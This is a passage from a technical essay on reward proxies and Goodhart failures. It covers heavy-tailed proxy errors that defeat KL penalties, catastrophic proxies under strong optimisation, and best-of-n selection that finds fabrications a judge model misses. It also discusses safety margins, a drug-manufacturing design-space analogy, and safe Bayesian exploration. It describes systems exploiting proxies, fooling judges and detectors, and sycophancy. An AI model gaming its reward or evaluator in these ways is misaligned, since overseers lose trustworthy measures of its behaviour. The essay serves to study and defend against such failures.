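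Partial credit is a proxy parameter whose acceptable value depends on the starting policy as well as on the task. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to meet two constraints at once, such as starting its reply with a verb. When the model earned half a point for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. Both schemes tended to work when the two constraints were about equally hard for the untrained model.

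Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very improbable outputs have a negligible effect, but the probability threshold for this guarantee shrinks exponentially with training time. In units where the model's feature vectors have length 1, each extra unit of time reduces the threshold by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An error that has a negligible effect in a short training run may therefore matter in a longer one.

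A reward model's errors are also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Shang and colleagues tried 13 reward models on each of four language models. A measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4.

### The pessimistic argument

Several theoretical results suggest that strong enough optimisation makes almost any proxy unacceptable. They support different premises of the argument for this conclusion, and there is a reply to each.

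**Optimisers take resources from whatever the proxy leaves out.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models value as a list of attributes and gives conditions under which any proxy that omits one of them leads to catastrophe. For example, suppose an optimiser has ten hours to divide between writing (x) and checking (y), the true value is x·y, and the proxy counts only x. Starting from two hours of each, the optimiser first spends the six spare hours on writing, which raises the true value from 4 to 16. After that, it can raise the proxy only by taking hours from checking, and the true value falls to 0.

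Neth replied that a proxy can include every attribute and still be simpler than the true objective. In the example, the proxy w·ln x + (1 − w)·ln y leads to 10w hours of writing. If the true value must be at least 16, every w from 0.2 to 0.8 is acceptable, even with perfect optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reply has limits. A proxy that increases with every attribute always leads to an efficient outcome, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, but every efficient outcome can result from some such proxy. If a restaurant could sacrifice all customer satisfaction to serve the most meals possible, some proxy that increases with both would lead it to do so. Designers therefore still have to find acceptable weights, even when the proxy includes every attribute.

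**A penalty for departing from the original model may not stop optimisation from exploiting the proxy's error.** Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the proxy score, in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs is from the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size increases.

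Suppose the original model has a one in 10¹² chance of producing a response that the proxy overrates by a million points. A new policy that produces it once in 1,000 responses raises the average proxy score by 1,000 points, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.02. If another response is overrated by 100 million points and has a chance of one in 10¹⁶, producing it once in 10,000 responses raises the average by 10,000 points, with a divergence of about 0.003. The second policy gains more with less divergence, so no fixed weight on the KL penalty is high enough to prevent this kind of exploitation. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, large errors are so improbable that the KL penalty grows faster than the gain.

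A ceiling on the proxy score limits the gain. A penalty on √χ² also works in this example, because √χ² is about 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so any weight above 1 cancels the gain. Best-of-50 can have a KL divergence of up to 2.9, but it would select the overrated response in the first case only about once in 20 billion tries. Wahi points out more generally that policies can't be ranked by vulnerability using only their distance from the original model. A heavy tail also doesn't have to cause a disaster. In the example, at least 99.9% of responses still come from the original model, so unless the overrated response is itself disastrous, the main loss is that optimisation brings no benefit.

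**People's choices reflect both means and ends, and treating means as ends even slightly can ruin the result.** Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a common method of learning rewards from choices can mistake such a means for an end. In the paper's example, an agent waits in a common state until it can move to an intermediate state, for a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a reward of M before starting again.

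If M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of p instead of −1. Staying there then earns p per step, while a full cycle earns (100 + p)/102 per step, so staying is better under the proxy once p exceeds about 0.99. The agent still behaves optimally at p = 0.9, but at p = 1 it stays in the intermediate state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. An error of about 2 in the intermediate state's reward, or 2% of the goal's value, is enough to cause this.

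Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their example. They expect similar failures where valuable states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat, but they say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. Designers can sometimes remove the problem by changing the proxy's form. For example, if the proxy gave the reward p only on arrival in the intermediate state, staying there would add no reward.

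No practical test excludes every dangerous proxy. Cross and colleagues consider a finite set of outcomes, none of which people rate as perfect. They prove that if a test allows a proxy to be wrong about even one outcome, some proxy that passes will lead to the worst outcome under unlimited optimisation. In a continuous world, such a proxy exists however strict the test is, as long as the test samples from a spread-out distribution and tolerates some error. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true objective at its worst point.

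One of their examples has two trains at a junction. People value the four possible switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The proxy agrees except that it gives the crash a value of 1. An optimiser of strength k multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(k × proxy value) and rescales. If the crash starts with a probability of 0.1% and the other outcomes are equally likely, the average true value changes like this:

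| Strength k | Probability of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues say that the proxy in their continuous proof is "not particularly natural", and that the result doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The theorem also concerns the limit of unlimited optimisation, while the table shows that moderate optimisation can help even with a catastrophic proxy. But a designer who tests only up to k = 10 would see steady improvement.

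**Designers cannot supply enough information to make a proxy safe.** *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that when very capable agents pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, a safe proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of an agent that optimises a random reward.

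The size of this bound depends heavily on the inputs. If acceptable performance is 0.5, the random-reward figure is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is manageable. The argument for catastrophe relies on Marklund and colleagues' much larger estimate that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent. They also prove that, for any amount of information, some proxy combined with some limited optimisation strength does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof doesn't show designers how to find that combination.

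### When the judge is another proxy

An acceptability criterion needs a measure of the outcome, and for many tasks that measure is a second proxy. Strong optimisation can then make the map inaccurate as well as worsen the system's behaviour.

Suppose that 1% of a language model's answers contain a fabrication, and that a judge model catches four fifths of these. The remaining fifth are persuasive enough to fool it. Suppose also that the proxy ranks fabrications above honest answers and the persuasive ones highest of all. Best-of-n then gives these results:

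| Candidates n | Answers with a fabrication | Failures that the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% |
| 500 | 99% | 36% |
| 2,000 | nearly 100% | 1.8% |

With a limit of 2% on reported failures, the map would mark both n = 1 and n = 2,000 as acceptable. The search found the answers on which the proxy and the judge are both wrong, even though the judge has not changed and the proxy never used its verdicts.

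A held-out measure, which nobody has used for training, selection or tuning, can expose errors it doesn't share with the proxy. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was measured separately, stayed the same, showing that the gain was not real. A second judge that favoured the same vocabulary would probably have passed more explanations too.

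A held-out measure also loses its independence as it is used to choose settings. Choosing the best of 100 settings by a judge's score favours settings that the judge overrates. Fresh test data can correct for luck in the sample, but if the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of bad answer, it will do so in the fresh data too.

Human checks can repair some of this damage. In the example with 2,000 candidates, almost every answer contains a persuasive fabrication. Even if a reviewer who looks up the sources recognises only one in ten of these fabrications, checking 30 answers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers are much less useful for finding rare failures, which can take thousands of checks. Reviewers also can't report errors they can't recognise, and their approval is itself a proxy, as the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

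To reduce the need for human checking, Pan and colleagues gave automatic detectors one trusted policy, which people had verified as acceptable, and had them flag policies that behaved too differently from it. A score of 50% is no better than chance. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task, and each of the three scored below 60% on at least one task. Pan and colleagues add that developers could use a detector in training to discourage bad behaviour, but the policy would then be optimising against the detector, which would have to withstand attempts to fool it.

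## Using a map: margins, cautious steps and when to redraw it

A map usually leaves designers with many acceptable settings. It makes sense to choose one that will still be acceptable if the parameters turn out to be somewhat wrong. The setting with the highest proxy score is a poor choice. At its preferred speed, the delivery robot scores a²/2b, so with b fixed at 1, the score keeps rising with a until the robot reaches the boundary. Scores at different settings also aren't comparable, because their units change with the weights.

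### Margins in units of parameter error

A weight can be wrong even if the designers set it themselves. If the robot's wear sensor reads 5% low, the effect is the same as cutting b by 5%. Designers should therefore compare the distance to the boundary with the size of the errors they expect.

Take a = 0.8 and b = 1, with the tail-loss limit of 0.4 in force. The robot becomes unacceptable if a rises by 0.248 or if b falls by 0.237, so the boundary looks about equally far away in both directions. But suppose that the typical error (one standard deviation) is 2% for a and 10% for b. Then a would have to be wrong by 15 typical errors, and b by only 2.4. Because this boundary is a straight line, we can combine the two:

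z = (1.048b − a) / √(σ_a² + 1.048²σ_b²),

where σ_a and σ_b are the typical errors. This gives 2.3, slightly less than 2.4 because both weights can be wrong at once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of being over the limit is about 1%.

The next table assumes a typical error of 5% in each weight and compares several operating points.

| Chosen speed a/b | Simultaneous tolerance | Typical errors to the nearest boundary | Chance of being outside the region | Extra delivery time |
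|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.7 | 25% | none |
| 0.95 | 4.9% | 1.4 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 7.6% | 2.1 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 3.8 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 0.72 | 18% | 5.0 | almost 0 | 39% |

At the nominal setting, *a* alone can rise by only 4.8%. Slowing down by a tenth removes most of the risk. Slowing down by another tenth adds more delivery time, with much less risk left to remove. Below a speed of about 0.72, the tolerance shrinks again because the robot approaches the minimum useful speed. Designers can also choose a tolerance first, then use the most useful setting that has it. For a tolerance of 10%, that is a speed of about 0.85.

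The smallest probabilities shouldn't be taken literally, because the chance of a mistake in the estimate of the typical error is much higher than one in 10,000.

The map has errors too, so the margin should start from the edge of the settings it shows to be acceptable. With 10,000 runs per setting, the undecided band begins at a speed of about 1.00. The nominal setting then has no demonstrated margin at all, and a speed of 0.8 has a tolerance of 11% instead of 13%. (TurnTrout's α-buffer is a margin of a similar kind, expressed as a ratio.)

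When there is no formula for the boundary, designers can test the corners of a small box around the setting they favour. If three weights may each be off by 10%, the box has eight corners, which require eight more training runs. Acceptable outcomes at all eight are good evidence that the whole box is acceptable, but not proof, since the outcome may be worse somewhere inside it.

### The design space in drug manufacturing

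Drug companies have worked with approved maps of this kind for more than fifteen years. The rules are in guideline Q8(R2) from ICH, through which regulators and the industry agree on technical standards. The guideline defines a design space as the combination and interaction of material properties and process parameters "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality", which makes it a demonstrated acceptable region. A proven acceptable range, the interval that one-at-a-time analysis finds, is a range of one process parameter within which the product meets its quality criteria while the others stay constant.

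ICH accepts that experiments on single parameters can provide useful knowledge, but states that a combination of proven acceptable ranges "does not constitute a design space". The robot example shows why, since 42% of the box formed by its two original intervals fails once the tail-loss limit applies.

In one of ICH's examples, more than 80% of a tablet must dissolve, and the amount that dissolves depends on two parameters of the step that turns powder into granules. Parameter 2 may lie between 0 and 1.5 when parameter 1 is 46, and parameter 1 may lie between 43 and 54 when parameter 2 is 0.8. The manufacturer can register the whole curved region of acceptable settings, or a smaller rectangle in which parameter 1 runs from 44 to 53 and parameter 2 from 0 to 1.1. The rectangle excludes some acceptable settings, but within it operators can adjust one parameter without checking the other. A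 simultaneous tolerance gives the robot the same kind of rectangle. At a = 0.85 and b = 1, a tolerance of 10% lets a vary from 0.765 to 0.935 and b from 0.9 to 1.1.

The manufacturer proposes the design space, and the regulator assesses and approves it. The manufacturer can then move around inside the space without new approval, because this does not count as a change. Moving outside it normally starts a regulatory approval process. The manufacturer may maintain the mathematical model behind the design space under its own quality system, as long as the space stays the same. Enlarging, shrinking or redefining the space is subject to regional rules. EMA's *ICH Q8 (R2) Pharmaceutical development*, the European regulator's page on the guideline, presents this as an exchange in which greater understanding of the process can justify more flexible regulation.

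ICH calls it helpful but not essential for manufacturers to find the "edge of failure", the point at which the process fails. A manufacturer that hasn't found it can measure its margin only to the edge of the approved space, which gives a cautious estimate that may understate the real margin.

Manufacturers can develop a design space on small equipment, but must then justify applying it to full production. If the design space is meant to cover several scales, ICH asks them to describe it in terms that don't depend on scale. For a product sensitive to shear during mixing, they could specify the shear rate instead of the stirrer speed.

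The analogy with a trained system is weakest here. A mixer obeys the same physics from one day to the next, and the granules do not adapt to the dissolution test. Raw materials vary, but the manufacturer can measure them and adjust. A learned policy can change each time developers train it, even if the proxy's weights stay the same, and a larger network may exploit a flaw in the proxy that a smaller one did not. Developers have no dependable equivalent of the shear rate for transferring a map from a small model to a large one.

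Moving freely within an approved region is therefore best suited to a frozen model whose operators adjust only settings such as a decision threshold. If the reward weights change, the retrained policy needs its own test, even if the new weights are well inside the approved region.

### Exploring when a failed trial does harm

Level-set estimation will include some failed trials, which are harmless in a simulator but can harm a patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for problems where every trial has to stay above a safety threshold. Sui and colleagues tried it on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

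SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation. Like level-set estimation, Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose trials, but it looks for the best setting instead of the boundary. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes SafeOpt from constrained Bayesian optimisation, where the final setting has to meet the limits but the trials do not. Some methods in between allow a fixed number of failures.

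*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out the procedure in detail. For a loss that must stay below a limit, it works like this:

1. Start from a safe seed, meaning one or more settings already known to be acceptable.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the trials so far and calculate an interval μ ± βσ for the loss at each setting. A larger β makes the intervals wider and the search more cautious.
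3. Assume that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings. If the upper end of the interval at a safe setting x is u(x), the loss at another setting x′ is at most u(x) + L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between them. If this is within the limit, add x′ to the safe set.
4. Find the safe settings that might be the best, and those where a good result would enlarge the safe set. Among all of these, try the one with the widest interval.
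5. Update the model and repeat.

The original SafeOpt applies the safety threshold to the same quantity it tries to maximise. This would be a mistake with a proxy, because a high proxy score is not evidence of safety. SafeOpt-MC, the version in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), models the safety limits as functions separate from the objective, so designers can use the measures in their acceptability criterion as those functions.

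As an example of the expansion, we hold the robot's b at 1 and start from a = 0.75. We assume we can measure the tail loss exactly and know that it rises by at most 2 per unit of a. The simplest cautious search always moves to the furthest setting this assumption allows.

| Trial | a | Tail loss | Furthest safe setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.225 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.294 | 1.016 |
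| 4 | 1.016 | 0.360 | 1.036 |
| 5 | 1.036 | 0.385 | 1.044 |

The steps get shorter as the loss approaches 0.4, and the search nears the true edge at 1.048 without crossing it. Each trial stands for thousands of deliveries. Even at a = 0.75, the robot reaches three times its chosen speed in 1% of deliveries. The method keeps the tail loss within its limit but doesn't prevent individual breaches.

A good seed often comes from current practice. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied SafeOpt-MC to simulated mobile networks, where a badly tilted antenna can leave users without coverage. Engineers usually know some safe tilts from existing networks. But a cautious search from a poorly placed seed may never reach the best settings, because it can't cross unsafe ones on the way. Castell Blasco and Bouton therefore added data from the most similar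 antenna and treated it as less certain than direct measurements. Their method reached the best tilt about seven trials sooner, which could save a week in a live network where each trial takes a day.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The robot example also shows how the method fails. Between the first two trials in the table, the tail loss rises by 0.6 per unit of a. An analyst who took 0.6 as the maximum slope would allow a to go up to 1.167, where the tail loss is 0.547. The slope doubles at a = 0.9375, where the moderate speed errors start to exceed the limit, and the analyst could not have predicted this from the first two trials.

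Outcomes often change faster on the unsafe side. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the distance shrinks towards zero, and with 1.0001 it grows exponentially. Data from the safe side alone can therefore make the outcome look smoother than it is. Where a proxy's outcome jumps between policies, no finite L is correct.

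The intervals depend on their own smoothness assumption. To choose β properly, the analyst needs an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a system. Most users set β to 2 or 3 instead, which loses the guarantee. If the model is right, an interval of two standard deviations covers the truth at any one setting about 95% of the time, but safety requires the intervals to hold at every setting the search relies on, in every round.

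*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests the rule of thumb. With β = 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 simulated runs on one test function. The other assumptions were favourable, since the noise followed a bell curve and the maximum slope came from the function itself.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong norm by running SafeOpt on a function with a true norm of 5. With an assumed upper bound of 1, SafeOpt made unsafe trials. With a bound of 25, it stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the available time. They saw the same pattern on simulated robots and vehicles, where too low a norm led to frequent violations, such as crashes of a lunar lander, and too high a norm mostly made the search too cautious or stopped it early.

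Tokmak and colleagues' own method estimates the norm from the data, and it stayed safe in these tests. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 random functions. The guarantee still depends on the real function resembling the random functions used to make the estimate. They acknowledge that this assumption builds in prior beliefs about the system.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety only on a known maximum slope and a known maximum noise size, as in the robot example. Engineers can sometimes get a maximum slope from physics or a detailed simulation. I expect this to be hard for the weights of a learned system, because nobody has a comparable theory of how training responds to them.

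When a few violations are tolerable, designers can set a maximum rate for them. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that keeps violations below a chosen rate and returns to the standard of care when it can't find a setting that looks safe enough. When allowed more violations, it returned to the standard of care less often and found better settings.

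Searching only within an estimated safe set can reduce violations even if the estimate is imperfect. In a simulation of aircraft assembly, *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports no violations for three methods that do this, against an average violation rate of 39% for an unconstrained search. However, each method had only five trials, and the unconstrained rate varied widely between trials.

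### When to redraw the map

A map describes one combination of policy, proxy, optimiser and environment, and a change in any of them can make it outdated. ICH suggests that manufacturers monitor whether a process still performs as its design space predicts, for example by analysing trends in routine production. ICH adds in a question-and-answer document that continuous verification can replace traditional validation for the first commercial batches and for later process changes. Designers of a proxy need similar monitoring, with a separate check for each kind of change.

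| Event | Why the map may no longer apply | Monitoring that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The results belong to the old policy | Repeat the acceptance tests on every new policy, and compare its behaviour with the old one's |
| A new reward signal | The map has no axis for the new weight | Log every term in the proxy and its share of the total score |
| A stronger optimiser | The boundary may have moved | Log model size, training length and number of candidates, and compare the proxy score with a held-out measure |
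| Changed users | The test cases no longer represent real use | Compare current requests with the test cases, and have people review a random sample of outcomes |
| A changed environment | Hazards may be more frequent or more severe | Compare the rates of hazards and breaches with those on the map |

A new term in the proxy can cause harm even if the old weights stay the same. Suppose another team adds a punctuality bonus of 0.05v to the robot's proxy. The chosen speed becomes (a + 0.05)/b, so at a = b = 1 the robot drives at 1.05 and exceeds the tail-loss limit. The old map still shows this setting as acceptable. A log of the proxy's terms would show the change before the robot made any deliveries.

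A stronger optimiser is harder to monitor after release, because the true reward can drop suddenly without any sign in the proxy score. Developers should therefore test before release whenever they increase optimisation strength. The held-out measure then serves as a backup to this testing.

Operators can detect a change in the environment by simple counting. The robot's map assumes that the threefold speed occurs in 1% of deliveries, or about 10 in every 1,000. If the operators investigate whenever they count 17 or more in a batch of 1,000, they will detect a doubled rate in about 78% of batches, with false alarms in about 3% of batches when the rate is still 1%. A wide margin gives them time to notice the change. At a speed of 0.8, a doubled rate raises the tail loss to 0.36, which is still acceptable, while at the nominal setting it makes the tail loss unacceptable.

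When a condition changes back and forth, such as the weather or the time of day, designers can add it to the map as another axis instead of redrawing the map each time. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes methods that do this, for example by choosing a climate controller's settings according to the outside temperature.

When monitoring shows that a map is out of date, its acceptable settings become undecided until someone tests them again. Operators need a fallback in the meantime, and it should not depend on the map, because the change may have made the original safe seed unsafe too. For example, if the threefold speed became four times as common, even a robot at 0.75 would have a tail loss of 0.6. The robot's fallback could be a mechanical speed limiter or a stop.
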